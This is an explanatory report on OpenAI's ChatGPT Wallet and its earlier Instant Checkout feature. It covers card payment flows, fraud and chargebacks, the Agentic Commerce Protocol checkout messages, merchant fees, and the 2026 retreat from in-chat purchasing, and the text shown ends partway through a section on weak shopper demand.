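# ChatGPT Wallet compared with OpenAI's earlier Instant Checkout

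## What happens when someone pays by card online

Instant Checkout and ChatGPT Wallet are OpenAI features that let people buy things from other businesses through its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which put a Buy button inside the conversation, on September 29, 2025 (*Buy it in ChatGPT*, 2025). It introduced ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The wallet gives OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, a way to pay at a retailer's own checkout.

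ChatGPT Wallet and Instant Checkout both pass card payments to the same kinds of companies that handle any other online order, and retailers have the same worries about fraud. This section therefore starts with an ordinary purchase that doesn't involve AI.

### An ordinary purchase

Suppose a shopper orders a $100 pair of shoes from an online store and types a card number, an expiration date and a security code into the checkout page. The money has to travel from the shopper's bank, called the issuing bank because it issued the card, to the store's bank, called the acquiring bank. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the two banks. Many stores also use a payment provider, such as Stripe or Adyen, to process card payments for them.

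According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024), software behind the checkout page captures the card details and sends them to the payment provider, which forwards them to the acquiring bank and on to the card network. The network uses the first six to eight digits of the card number to identify the issuing bank and pass the request to it.

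The issuing bank then has to approve or decline the payment, a step called authorization. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013) summarizes a tutorial on this process that Mastercard gave to Federal Reserve analysts. Automated tests check that the card is valid, that the account is open and in good standing, and that it has enough buying power left for the purchase. Anti-fraud controls apply at various points. The store gets the answer within seconds and, if the payment is approved, can tell the shopper that the order has gone through.

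No money has moved yet, as Payments Dive, a trade news site, points out. The store saves the approved order and sends it to its bank (the acquiring bank) in a batch with others, typically at least once a day. The card network sorts the batches and works out how much each issuing bank owes (clearing), and the issuing banks then pay the acquiring banks (settlement). These steps usually take one to three business days in total. The store often has its money sooner because its bank advances the sum, in effect a short loan.

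Card fees are typically 1%–3% of the sale. If the fee on a $100 sale is 3%, the store keeps $97, and its acquiring bank, the issuing bank and the service providers share the other $3. American Express payments involve fewer companies than Visa or Mastercard payments because American Express acts as the network, the issuing bank and the acquiring bank.

In this example the shoe store is the merchant of record, the business that is legally the seller, takes the payment and is responsible for tax, refunds and disputes. OpenAI is not the seller when someone buys the shoes through ChatGPT, though a shopper might reasonably think it is. Under Instant Checkout, the store remained the merchant of record and was responsible for delivery, returns and support. With the wallet, too, users deal directly with businesses, which keep control of pricing, delivery and returns, according to Newsroom America's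 *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's announcement.

Both features also rely on payment tokens. Sharing a card number is risky because anyone who has it can try to spend with it. A payment token is a substitute for the real card details, and its issuer can restrict where, when or for how much it works. The tokens in Instant Checkout worked only for a specific amount at a specific merchant. With the wallet, the card network supplies a token that has its own card number, security code and expiration date, so it can be entered in a normal checkout form. A restricted token is much less useful to a thief than the card itself. But hiding the card number does not prove that the person using the token has the cardholder's permission, and a store that wrongly accepts a payment can lose both the goods and the money.

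### Why stores fear fraud and bots

In a physical shop, the terminal can read the chip in the customer's card. An online store has only what somebody typed, so the industry calls the purchase a card-not-present transaction. The three-digit code on the back of the card often stands in for a signature, as Herbst-Murphy notes. A thief who has copied both the card number and the code therefore has much of what a checkout page asks for. Because of the extra risk, the fee that goes to the issuing bank is slightly higher for online purchases than for those in a shop.

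In the US in 2023, card-not-present purchases made up 34.4% of debit and prepaid transactions by number and almost half by value, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. They accounted for 54.3% of fraud losses among the larger banks that had to report fraud, only somewhat more than their share of spending. The bigger problem for stores is that they absorbed 65.1% of card-not-present fraud losses, while banks and cardholders bore the rest. The survey does not cover credit cards, which may differ.

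Using the same data, Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed found that the rate of card-not-present fraud on debit cards rose between 2021 and 2023. That rate was higher than the rates for cards in Australia (about $19 for every $10,000 spent) and the European Economic Area (about $10).

A store incurs these losses through a dispute, or chargeback. If a thief placed the shoe order, the real cardholder notices the charge and complains to the issuing bank. That bank sends the dispute to the store's card processor, which forwards it to the store (Visa, 2019). The store can accept the claim and pay, or contest it with documents. If the issuing bank finds against the store, it takes the $100 back from the store's acquiring bank, which charges the store, and the store has already lost the shoes. An acquiring bank that expects many disputes may also hold back part of a store's takings until the time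 for complaints has passed.

The store can lose a sale that the issuing bank approved, because the approval shows that the account had money available but not who entered the card details.

Some disputes don't involve a thief. The goods may be defective or never arrive. A cardholder may not recognize a confusing merchant name and mistake the charge for fraud, a cause listed in Visa's *Other Fraud*. Other customers deny a purchase they authorized or falsely claim that nothing was delivered. The trade calls this friendly fraud, and Visa's *Chargebacks* describes it as a major and growing problem for merchants, who lose revenue, fees and staff time. To contest a fraud claim, a store needs some evidence that the cardholder placed the order, such as an extra identity check that the buyer passed at the time.

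Stores prefer to catch fraudulent orders before they ship. They do this with a risk system, which is software that scores an order for likely fraud and can decline or cancel it. It might check whether the delivery address matches the card's billing address, or how many different cards the same device has tried in the past hour. Stricter settings stop more fraud but also turn away more honest customers, so each store has to balance lost sales against lost goods.

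Bots make the choice harder. Resellers use them to buy scarce stock, such as concert tickets or limited-edition sneakers, faster than a person can fill in a form. Thieves use them to test stolen cards by running long lists of card numbers through a checkout, often for small amounts, to learn which ones still work. The store pays the processing costs and later faces disputes over the charges that succeeded. Retailers have therefore treated automated checkout as a warning sign and set up defenses to block it. OpenAI now wants them to let some of these programs through. Pogorelec (2026) observed in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, when the wallet launched, that retailers with such defenses must separate the bots they want from the ones they don't.

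### Three ways to buy through a chatbot

A purchase that starts in ChatGPT can end in one of three ways, depending on who pays and where, and each way requires different things from the store.

Instant Checkout let the user pay inside the chat by tapping Buy and confirming the order, shipping and payment details. ChatGPT passed the order to the store, which accepted or declined it and, if it accepted, charged the card through its own payment provider. To take part, a store had to connect its systems to ChatGPT through a shared standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and accept that shoppers would not pass through the store's own checkout page. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *How OpenAI and Stripe's latest move could blow up online shopping* that merchants who joined would give up some control over their direct relationship with customers.

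The user can instead pay on the merchant's page. ChatGPT helps find the shoes, then sends the user to the store's website to buy them. Merchants can also build ChatGPT apps, which are programs that run inside ChatGPT, but Forrester, a research firm, observed in spring 2026 that most merchants with such apps appeared to redirect customers to their own sites to pay. The store can keep its checkout and fraud defenses as they are, since a person still fills in the form.

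Finally, an agent can pay on the merchant's page, which is what ChatGPT Wallet is for. The agent fills in the store's usual checkout form with what looks like an ordinary card number. Because the store does not need a special connection to ChatGPT, this can work at a very wide range of stores. When Visa announced in June 2026 that it had embedded its payment network in ChatGPT, Fortune (2026) reported that agents could potentially buy from any merchant that accepts Visa. Visa's earlier attempts had covered a single retailer or a small set of enrolled merchants.

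The word "potentially" matters in that sentence because a store where no one has heard of the wallet may automatically reject its orders. OpenAI itself acknowledges that websites must avoid blocking agents by accident, and that payment and risk systems must recognize an agent's purchase as legitimate.

### Who authorized the purchase?

A shopping agent can browse a site, pick a size, fill in the checkout form and place the order. OpenAI had already used the word "agent" for Instant Checkout, describing ChatGPT as the user's AI agent, passing information between user and merchant. The Stack's *OpenAI launches shopping inside ChatGPT* called this kind of language premature because a human still clicked the button. The objection was fair, because for payments it matters whether the cardholder carries out the purchase or only gives permission for it.

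In a simple fraud case, either the cardholder placed the order or someone else did without permission. An order placed by an agent fits neither description well. If a user asks for black running shoes under $100, the agent might order the wrong size or buy from a seller the user would never have chosen. The user asked for shoes but did not want these. The store may have done nothing wrong, since it received a valid order and shipped what the order specified. If the user disputes the charge, the bank has to work out what the user agreed to, and the store may have little evidence to offer because it never dealt with the user.

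The issuing bank has a related problem when it approves a payment, because it may not know whether a person or a program is making the request. In January 2026, Mastercard and Visa partnered with FIS, which supplies technology to banks, to help issuing banks identify and authorize purchases that agents start, according to Forrester.

Having the user approve every order is one way to reduce the uncertainty. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then confirms with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar security check. This creates a record of the purchase the user authorized the agent to make, according to Newsroom America. If the agent then buys exactly what the user saw, it is hard for the user to claim the purchase was unauthorized.

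A delegated purchase leaves no such record for the order, because the agent buys within limits the user set earlier. A user might tell an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price falls below $80, and the agent could then buy them while the user is asleep. The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba included an option for delegated purchases in the payment standard it launched in January 2026. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI's wallet currently requires a check for every purchase, but that the company expects users to be able to delegate purchases eventually.

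## September 2025: how Instant Checkout worked

Instant Checkout required the user to confirm every order in the chat, so it did not allow delegated purchases. OpenAI listed this confirmation among its safeguards when it launched the feature on September 29, 2025. People in the US could use it on ChatGPT's free, Plus and Pro plans. At first they could buy only one item at a time, and only from US sellers on the online marketplace Etsy.

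OpenAI promised that more than a million merchants on Shopify, a platform that runs online stores for other businesses, would follow soon, including Glossier, SKIMS, Spanx and Vuori. It also planned to let shoppers buy several items at once and to expand to more regions. The attraction for merchants was ChatGPT's audience, which OpenAI put at more than 700 million people a week.

When someone asked for the best running shoes under $100, ChatGPT showed products from across the web, with a Buy button on those that supported Instant Checkout. ChatGPT subscribers could pay with the card on file for their subscription. Others could enter a card or use an express option such as Link, Stripe's consumer payment service.

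The button used the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard that OpenAI and Stripe published on the same day. It defines the messages an AI agent and a store exchange during a purchase. Stripe argued that businesses could not realistically maintain a separate connection to every new AI agent, so one shared format would save them work. Anyone could build with ACP, but only OpenAI-approved partners could sell through Instant Checkout, according to ACP's *Product Feed Spec*.

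### What a store had to build

In *Agentic Commerce*, its documentation for merchants and developers, OpenAI asks a store to set up a product feed, a checkout connection and a way to accept payment.

The product feed is a file that lists what the store sells, with details such as prices, stock levels, images and shipping costs. A store first sent a sample so OpenAI could check that its systems read the file correctly. After that, OpenAI accepted updates as often as every 15 minutes. Without frequent updates, ChatGPT might offer shoes that had sold out or show last week's price.

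Forrester's *A Holiday Season Gift-Wrapped In Agentic Commerce* describes two switches for each product in the feed: `enable_search`, which let ChatGPT show the product, and `enable_checkout`, which let people buy it in the chat. If a store turned on only `enable_search`, ChatGPT would show the product but send buyers to the store's own website. A store that turned on checkout also had to supply links to its privacy policy and terms of service.

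The checkout connection took more work because the store had to program its servers to answer requests from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* defines five requests, which create, update, complete, cancel or look up a checkout session. The session is the store's record of one order in progress and holds the items, delivery address, shipping choice, prices and status.

When ChatGPT creates or changes an order, the store sends back the whole checkout session, even if only one detail has changed. ChatGPT displays the store's prices, tax and shipping charges rather than calculating them itself, so the checkout in the chat is a new front end for the store's existing order system.

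The store also had to send ChatGPT messages, called webhooks, when an order changed, for example when it shipped. Without them, someone who asked ChatGPT where their order was might get an outdated answer.

Some of the programming dealt with security and errors. ChatGPT signed its requests so the store could check where they came from, and it attached a unique code, called an idempotency key, to each one. If the connection dropped after the store charged the card but before ChatGPT got the reply, ChatGPT could resend the request with the same code, and the store would return the earlier result instead of charging the customer twice.

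Before going live, the store had to demonstrate all this in a test environment, including that the total changed with the shipping option, that it handled sold-out items and declined cards properly, and that repeated requests did no harm. OpenAI also told stores to allow requests from its published IP addresses. Otherwise, a store that blocked unfamiliar automated traffic could have rejected its own orders.

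OpenAI advertised that merchants already using Stripe could turn on these payments with as little as one line of code, but that covered only the payment step. A store still needed the feed and the checkout connection. For smaller merchants, a platform could handle most of the integration. Shopify sent its merchants' catalogs to OpenAI automatically, and *Implement the OpenAI module* describes a similar add-on from commercetools, another e-commerce software company, that formats the feed and keeps it up to date. A large retailer with its own systems had much more to build.

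### A $93 order, message by message

Suppose a store sells running shoes for $80. Standard shipping costs $6 and the tax at the buyer's address is $7, so the total is $93. The store has listed the shoes in its feed with both switches on. A user asks ChatGPT for running shoes under $100 and taps Buy on this pair.

**Create.** ChatGPT sends the store the product's ID and a quantity of one. The store opens a checkout session and replies with a session ID, the name of its payment provider (here, Stripe) and the price. Amounts in ACP are in cents, so the price appears as 8000. If ChatGPT hasn't sent an address, the store can't calculate shipping or tax, so it marks the session `not_ready_for_payment`.

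The create request can contain several items, so the limit of one item at launch came from ChatGPT rather than from the protocol. ACP did limit each order to one delivery address and one shipping choice.

**Update.** The user gives an address, and ChatGPT passes it on. The store replies with the tax and the available shipping options. In OpenAI's example, the store selects the cheapest option by default, which here is standard shipping at $6. The specification also gives the formula for the total:

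total = items − discounts + shipping + tax + fees

For the shoes, the total in cents is 8000 − 0 + 600 + 700 + 0 = 9300, or $93. The status changes to `ready_for_payment`. This user keeps standard shipping, but if they chose express shipping for $15, ChatGPT would send another update and the store would reply with a total of $102.

**Delegate the payment.** The user confirms the purchase. OpenAI now needs to give the store a way to charge the card without giving it the card number, so it asks Stripe for a payment token. Under ACP, the request contains the card details and an "allowance," which is a list of limits on how the store can use them. For the shoes, the allowance would look like this:

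| Field | Value for the shoes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `reason` | `one_time` | Rules out using the token for other purchases |
| `max_amount` | 9300 | Caps the charge at $93 |
| `currency` | `usd` | Sets the currency to US dollars |
| `merchant_id` | The shoe store's ID | Names the store that can use the token |
| `checkout_session_id` | This order's ID | Links the token to this order |
| `expires_at` | A date and time | Sets when the token stops working |

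The request must also include at least one risk signal. The sample request in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* includes a score for stolen-card testing.

Stripe replies with a Shared Payment Token, which Stripe's *Shared payment tokens* defines as a limited reference to a payment method stored in the agent's Stripe account. The agent here is ChatGPT, so the card is stored in OpenAI's Stripe account, and the token refers to it without revealing the card number.

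For each token, Stripe records the seller, the maximum amount, the expiration time and how much the seller has charged so far. The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has a $10 limit and expires 24 hours after creation. With a $93 limit, the shoe store could not charge $150 by mistake. A thief who copied the token also could not spend it at another store.

These limits work only if the payment provider enforces them. Worldpay, another provider that supports ACP, tells merchants that it checks OpenAI's limits before processing a payment.

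**Complete.** ChatGPT sends the store the token and the buyer's name, email address and billing address. The store runs its own fraud checks and can still refuse the order. If it accepts, it asks Stripe to charge $93 using the token. Stripe looks up the card, and the payment goes to the issuing bank for approval like any other online purchase.

If the bank approves, the store marks the session `completed` and sends back an order number and a link to track the order. If something goes wrong, the store sends an error code such as `payment_declined` or `out_of_stock`, and ChatGPT tells the user. Another code covers cases that require 3-D Secure, an extra identity check by the cardholder's bank.

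**Order updates.** The store tells OpenAI that the order exists, then sends updates when it confirms the order and ships the shoes. If the buyer returns them, the store refunds the $80 and sends an update that lists the refund.

The user can back out at any point before the order is complete, and ChatGPT can then ask the store to cancel the session. Once the order is complete, the cancel request no longer works, and a buyer who changes their mind would have to contact the store, as with any other online order.

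### Who held the card and who made the sale

ChatGPT collected the card details, the payment provider turned them into a token, and the store charged the token. The store usually never saw the card number. Large merchants that securely store card numbers themselves could instead connect to OpenAI directly, but they then received card data and had to follow the card industry's security rules for handling it.

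OpenAI preferred to send the payment provider a network token, which the card network supplies. Not every card supported these tokens, so OpenAI sometimes had to send the real card number. It said it planned to use only network tokens as more cards supported them.

Because the store was the merchant of record, its name appeared on the buyer's card statement, as if the buyer had ordered on its website. The store also calculated and paid the sales tax and was responsible for chargebacks.

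Instant Checkout could make fraud harder for a store to spot. On its own website, a store's risk system can check which device a shopper uses and how they browse, but an Instant Checkout shopper might never have visited the site. Stripe tried to make up for the missing information by offering its own fraud scores, including to stores that used another payment processor. The store still had to decide whether to accept the order, and it bore the loss if it decided wrongly.

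A store also lost some control over what the buyer saw. Many checkout pages invite customers to join a mailing list or offer special delivery options. Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service* (July 2026 version) warns merchants that such features may not carry over to purchases made through an AI company's interface. The terms cover selling through AI services in general, but the problem applies to any checkout that another company displays.

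### What it cost

Users paid nothing extra for Instant Checkout. Merchants paid OpenAI a fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI called the fee small but did not give the rate in its launch announcement.

Four months later, Choudhary (2026) reported in *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee if customers buy* that Shopify merchants would pay OpenAI 4% of sales made through ChatGPT's checkout, on top of Shopify's normal charges. PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales* gives the same rate, and according to Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce*, OpenAI confirmed it directly. The rate therefore looks reliable for Shopify merchants, though Forrester noted that it was unclear whether other merchants would pay the same.

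A 4% fee on the $80 shoes comes to $3.20. Neither Choudhary nor Forrester says whether the fee also applied to shipping and tax. If it did, the store would owe 4% of $93, or $3.72.

The store also paid for card processing. Shopify commonly charges 2.9% plus 30 cents, which is about $3.00 on a $93 payment. The two fees would total $6.20, or $6.72 if OpenAI's fee applied to the full amount. Either way, the store would lose about 7% of the payment, which matches Forrester's estimate.

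Forrester pointed out that 7% was about half of what Amazon takes from its sellers. Chris Jones of PSE Consulting, a payments consultancy, told Choudhary that 4% was broadly in line with what smaller US merchants already paid for card processing. That comparison slightly favors OpenAI, because these merchants had to pay for card processing on top of the 4%. Jones also argued that people who buy through a chatbot already know what they want, and that sellers have always paid more to reach such customers.

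That argument is stronger if the store would otherwise have missed the sale. A shopper who found the shoes in ChatGPT might well have bought them on the store's website anyway, in which case the store would have paid $3.20 for very little. Merchants could opt out of ChatGPT's checkout, and PYMNTS reported that their products would still appear in AI answers with links to their own sites. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot charged no extra fee at the time.

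OpenAI also said that its fee did not affect merchants' prices. This may have been true at launch, but OpenAI could not guarantee that it would stay true, because merchants set their own prices. Forrester advised merchants to build the fee into their prices or keep products with small markups out of chatbots.

### Did Instant Checkout affect what ChatGPT recommended?

OpenAI earned a fee on Instant Checkout purchases, which gave it a reason to recommend products that offered Instant Checkout. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that product results were unsponsored and "ranked purely on relevance to the user," that the fee did not influence them, and that ChatGPT did not prefer items with Instant Checkout.

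According to the announcement, when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them using factors such as availability, price, quality, whether a merchant was the primary seller, and whether it had enabled Instant Checkout. OpenAI said it did this to "optimize the user experience."

The two statements are compatible if one is about how ChatGPT ranks products and the other is about how it ranks stores selling the same product. Suppose three stores sell the same running shoes for $80 and only one has Instant Checkout. According to OpenAI, this does not help the shoes rank above other brands. But once the user has picked the shoes, ChatGPT may list the store with Instant Checkout above the other two.

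The ranking of merchants mattered only when several of them sold the same product. It was irrelevant to an Etsy seller who made one-of-a-kind mugs, but it could decide which store got the sale of a well-known brand's product. A store that carried well-known brands had a reason to join Instant Checkout even if it disliked the fee, because a competitor that joined might be ranked above it.

OpenAI had a plausible defense, since buying in the chat takes fewer steps and some users would prefer it. But the factor that was supposed to help users also helped OpenAI, which earned its fee only when the purchase went through Instant Checkout. The announcement did not say how much weight the factor carried, so merchants could not tell whether it only broke ties or could outweigh a lower price elsewhere.

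OpenAI told merchants in its documentation that adding optional details to their product feeds, such as reviews, extra images and performance data, would improve their products' ranking. This could be because ChatGPT judges relevance better when it has more information about a product. Still, a store that supplied a detailed feed could gain an advantage over one that did not, even with `enable_checkout` turned off.

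## October 2025 to March 2026: few merchants, weak sales and the retreat

OpenAI spent the autumn of 2025 signing up large partners for Instant Checkout. By March 2026, only a few merchants were selling through it, shoppers were buying little, and OpenAI was returning checkout to retailers.

### New partners and late promises

On October 14, 2025, two weeks after the launch, Walmart (2025) announced that its customers would be able to "simply chat and buy" in ChatGPT. According to *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026), the company put about 200,000 products on sale there in November. Shoppers who found other Walmart products in ChatGPT had to click through to the company's website to buy them.

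Two weeks after Walmart's announcement, PayPal agreed to put its digital wallet inside ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *PayPal Reaches Deal to Put Digital Wallet Into OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2025) reported that shoppers would get several ways to pay, PayPal's buyer protection and order tracking. PayPal's shares, which had fallen almost 18% that year, rose 9.3% in early trading on the news.

OpenAI was still rebuilding its payment systems in February 2026, when Tech Brew's *Is OpenAI entering its e-commerce era?* summarized a report by The Information, a technology news site. According to the report, OpenAI planned to store card details on servers not tied to any one payment company, which could make it easier to use processors other than Stripe. It meant to unveil the system by the end of March.

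From December 2025, the grocery delivery company Instacart let ChatGPT users link their existing Instacart accounts and pay through them, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*. Customers ordered through Instacart's own ChatGPT app rather than a Buy button on a product listing. In late March 2026, however, Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* reported that the app sent customers to Instacart's website to pay. Instacart may have changed the arrangement in between.

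OpenAI was late in delivering what it had promised at launch. Tech Brew noted in February that checkout for Shopify merchants was not yet widely available. Shoppers still could not fill a cart with several items, and the feature had not expanded beyond the US. A Walmart executive told Fortune in January that the company's ChatGPT deal was in "very early days."

### How many merchants took part

About a dozen Shopify merchants seem to have been selling through several AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, though many reports of the retreat give that number for Instant Checkout alone. The number comes from Harley Finkelstein, Shopify's president, who spoke at a Morgan Stanley investor conference on March 3, 2026. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that he was counting merchants across all these tools. Quartr's *Shopify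 (SHOP) Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026 summary* (2026) also gives a dozen for Shopify's AI sales program as a whole. On that reading, a dozen at most sold through ChatGPT.

About a month earlier, Shopify had given Forrester a higher count for ChatGPT, closer to 30 and rising, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back*. The two numbers are hard to reconcile unless merchants dropped out in February or Shopify counted them differently, though Finkelstein may also have been speaking loosely. Either total was tiny, since OpenAI had promised more than a million Shopify merchants and 30 is 0.003% of a million.

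Even with few merchants, Instant Checkout offered many products. Etsy had millions of items available through it, from vases to keychains, according to Modern Retail. Someone looking for a handmade gift had plenty to choose from, although a user who wanted a particular brand of running shoes might never have seen a Buy button. If a lack of merchants had been the only problem, Etsy should have done well.

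### How much people bought

An Etsy spokesperson told Modern Retail that the company had not seen a large volume of sales from Instant Checkout, though it was getting useful traffic from ChatGPT's recommendations. Etsy gave no figures. The spokesperson said the limited sales were not very surprising, because ChatGPT was still new to many people as a place to shop.

The best-known evidence comes from Walmart. Daniel Danker, the executive vice president in charge of its AI products, told WIRED that the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who complete a purchase, was three times lower for products sold inside ChatGPT than for products that required shoppers to click through to Walmart's website. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported the same comparison.

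Neither Axios nor Modern Retail gives the two underlying rates, so the 3% in this example is assumed. If 30 out of 1,000 shoppers who click through to Walmart's website buy something, an in-chat rate one-third as high would mean 10 out of 1,000 shoppers buying inside ChatGPT.

That is a big difference, but Walmart compared different products and did not run a controlled experiment. The 200,000 items with a Buy button may have cost more than the rest of its range, or may have been things people buy less readily. In a controlled experiment, ChatGPT would have shown the same product to two randomly chosen groups, one with a Buy button and one with a link, and Walmart would have compared the sales.

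The shoppers may have differed too. Someone who clicks through to a store is probably keener to buy than someone looking at a list in a chat. For example, ChatGPT might show 1,000 people a frying pan with a Buy button, and 10 buy it. It might show another 1,000 people a similar pan with a link, which 333 click, and 10 of those buy. If Walmart measured the first group from when they saw the pan and the second from when they reached its website, the conversion rates would be 1% and 3%, even though the pans sold equally well. Danker's published remarks do not make clear how Walmart counted.

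Walmart had more data than it released and gave up on a partnership it had promoted heavily, so it presumably believed the gap was real. But it also had other reasons to prefer a checkout it controlled. The threefold gap is good evidence that the feature disappointed Walmart, but weaker evidence that paying in a chat makes people three times less likely to buy.

Other evidence of weak sales is more limited. Instacart told Modern Retail that only a very small percentage of its orders started with AI agents, but that figure covers all agents, and Instacart's customers were using its app. The Information's *OpenAI Scales Back Shopping Plans for ChatGPT* (2026) reported that people researched products in the chatbot without buying them there, but it relied on one person familiar with the project.

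Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter item, put the Buy button's conversion rate at less than 1%, compared with an industry average of 3%–4%. It gives no source, so the figure should not be treated as evidence.

### The retreat, March 3–24, 2026

On March 3, Shopify's chief financial officer told the Morgan Stanley conference that thousands more merchants would be live on AI applications within weeks, according to Reuters' *Shopify President Says Agentic Commerce Has The Opportunity To Increase E-Commerce's Total*. He may have been counting on Google and Microsoft as well as OpenAI, but his remark suggests that Shopify did not expect OpenAI, its best-known AI partner, to pull back the next day.

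Danker called Instant Checkout "a very temporary moment in time" at the same conference on March 4, as Mishra (2026) reports in *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps*. SureBright (2026), an e-commerce vendor, gives a longer version of the remark on its blog, which includes "by this time next month, you will not see that experience anymore."

The Information published its report at 5:20 p.m. Pacific time that day. OpenAI confirmed the change in a statement, which Shopifreaks' *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans* (2026) quotes. "Instant Checkout is moving to Apps, where purchases can happen more seamlessly," a spokesperson said, referring to merchants' apps, such as Instacart's. The Information wrote that the reasons for the change were unclear.

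Investors treated the news as good for companies that ChatGPT might have competed with. Shares in companies including DoorDash, Expedia and Booking Holdings rose between 3% and 13% on a day when the wider market fell. Martin Peers, who described the reaction in The Information's *OpenAI's Shopping Glitch*, thought reversing course after five months made OpenAI's management look amateurish. He thought management should have seen from the start how hard the project was.

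The Information followed up on March 11. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Moves Commerce Focus to Brand-Owned ChatGPT Apps*, OpenAI now said that apps would give merchants greater control. OpenAI first explained the change on its own website on March 24, in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). The post is mostly about better ways to browse and compare products. Further down, OpenAI says that the first version of Instant Checkout lacked "the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide," and that it would let merchants use their own checkouts while it worked on helping people find products.

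### Did OpenAI end Instant Checkout or only reduce it?

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI ended the feature or scaled it back. Forrester wrote that OpenAI had "nixed" it, and Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dated its removal to March 4, for both Shopify merchants and other retailers, "at least for now." That date looks too early for Walmart, because on March 4 Danker was still talking about an experience that was visible in ChatGPT and would be gone within a month.

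OpenAI never announced that it was closing the program. In its March 24 post, it said only that merchants may use their own checkouts. TechInformed noticed soon afterward that OpenAI's documentation still described Instant Checkout as available to approved partners. OpenAI's specification still described it that way in November 2026, with a form for merchants to apply.

Documentation does not show that anyone is using a feature, though, and companies often leave old instructions online. The merchants that had drawn attention to Instant Checkout had all moved away from it. Walmart ended its pilot in March. Etsy's spokesperson described Instant Checkout as going away and said the company was working on an app. OpenAI's help page *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT* says that users check out on the merchant's online store.

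OpenAI had thus ended Instant Checkout at its main partners but officially kept the program open. OpenAI and Stripe said they would keep developing the underlying technology, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, including for purchases through apps. American Banker's *Why OpenAI's checkout 'pivot' isn't a retreat from AI payments* argued that OpenAI was now sending purchases through other companies and had not given up on payments. That fairly described OpenAI's ambitions, but the company had still retreated from the Buy button, which it had planned to use to earn a fee on every sale.

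### Why so few merchants joined

Slow onboarding is the simplest explanation for the low merchant count. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had to set up each active retailer individually and that Finkelstein blamed the AI companies for the delay. Shopify had an interest in blaming them, but the claim fits the other evidence. Shopify already sent its merchants' catalogs to OpenAI automatically, so most merchants had little to build. If thousands were waiting to go live, as Shopify's chief financial officer suggested, a lack of willing stores was probably not the main constraint.

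IDC's *Is there a play for OpenAI in agentic commerce?* (2026) argued that OpenAI would need product listings, merchant relationships and years of transaction history to be a real commerce platform, and that companies that already had these could add AI to their own sites. This is a good argument against OpenAI building a platform like Shopify, but Instant Checkout was meant to use what Shopify, Etsy and Walmart already had, and all three had agreed to provide it.

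Merchants, not OpenAI, were responsible for collecting sales tax on the purchases people were making, as Stripe had said at launch. This makes sales tax a less convincing explanation for the retreat than it first appears. The Information reported in February that OpenAI still did not know how it would handle sales tax collection, and The Decoder repeated this when it covered the retreat.

Sales tax was mostly an obstacle to expanding Instant Checkout. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI is having trouble with e-commerce basics like sales tax* (2026) points out that Etsy and Shopify already handled tax on their sales. It also quotes The Information's warning that, to add more kinds of goods, including big brands, OpenAI might have to process more of each transaction itself and then collect the tax too.

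Even under the existing arrangement, state law could also have made OpenAI responsible for sales tax. Many states hold a marketplace responsible for tax on the sales it hosts, whatever its terms of service say. Shopifreaks argued that OpenAI was plainly a marketplace because it processed payments and took a cut. The cut is the stronger of the two reasons, since the store charged the card through its own payment provider. Tax may well have made OpenAI cautious about expanding, but it cannot explain why people did not buy from Etsy.

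OpenAI's explanation, a lack of flexibility, is vague, but retailers' complaints suggest what was missing. In October 2025, a senior executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout would need real-time inventory, coupons, promotions, customer data, loyalty programs and store pickup before it was "ready for prime time." Modern Retail reported that it never reached that point.

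Access to data was a particular complaint. According to Mishra, Etsy's spokesperson said that Instant Checkout mainly let the company see a transaction after the purchase was complete. An app could show Etsy what shoppers were doing earlier. If someone compared three necklaces in ChatGPT and bought one through Instant Checkout, Etsy would learn about the sale but might not know that the shopper had considered the other two.

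Retailers also wanted the chance to sell customers additional items. Marshal Cohen of Circana, a market research firm, told Modern Retail that a store that only fills orders for someone else's interface becomes a commodity business. A customer who buys shoes through a chat doesn't add the socks they might have bought on the store's own website. These worries give a store a reason to stay away even if the technology works perfectly, and a 4% fee would have added to its reluctance.

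OpenAI's explanation is believable but leaves out the weak sales. Retailers would probably have put up with a good deal of inflexibility if Instant Checkout had brought in a lot of money.

### Why so few shoppers bought

Danker said Walmart's sales were weak because people did not want to buy one thing at a time. Customers feared they would "receive five boxes when they actually just want it all in one," he told WIRED. Some already had other items in their Walmart carts and did not want to pay for one product separately.

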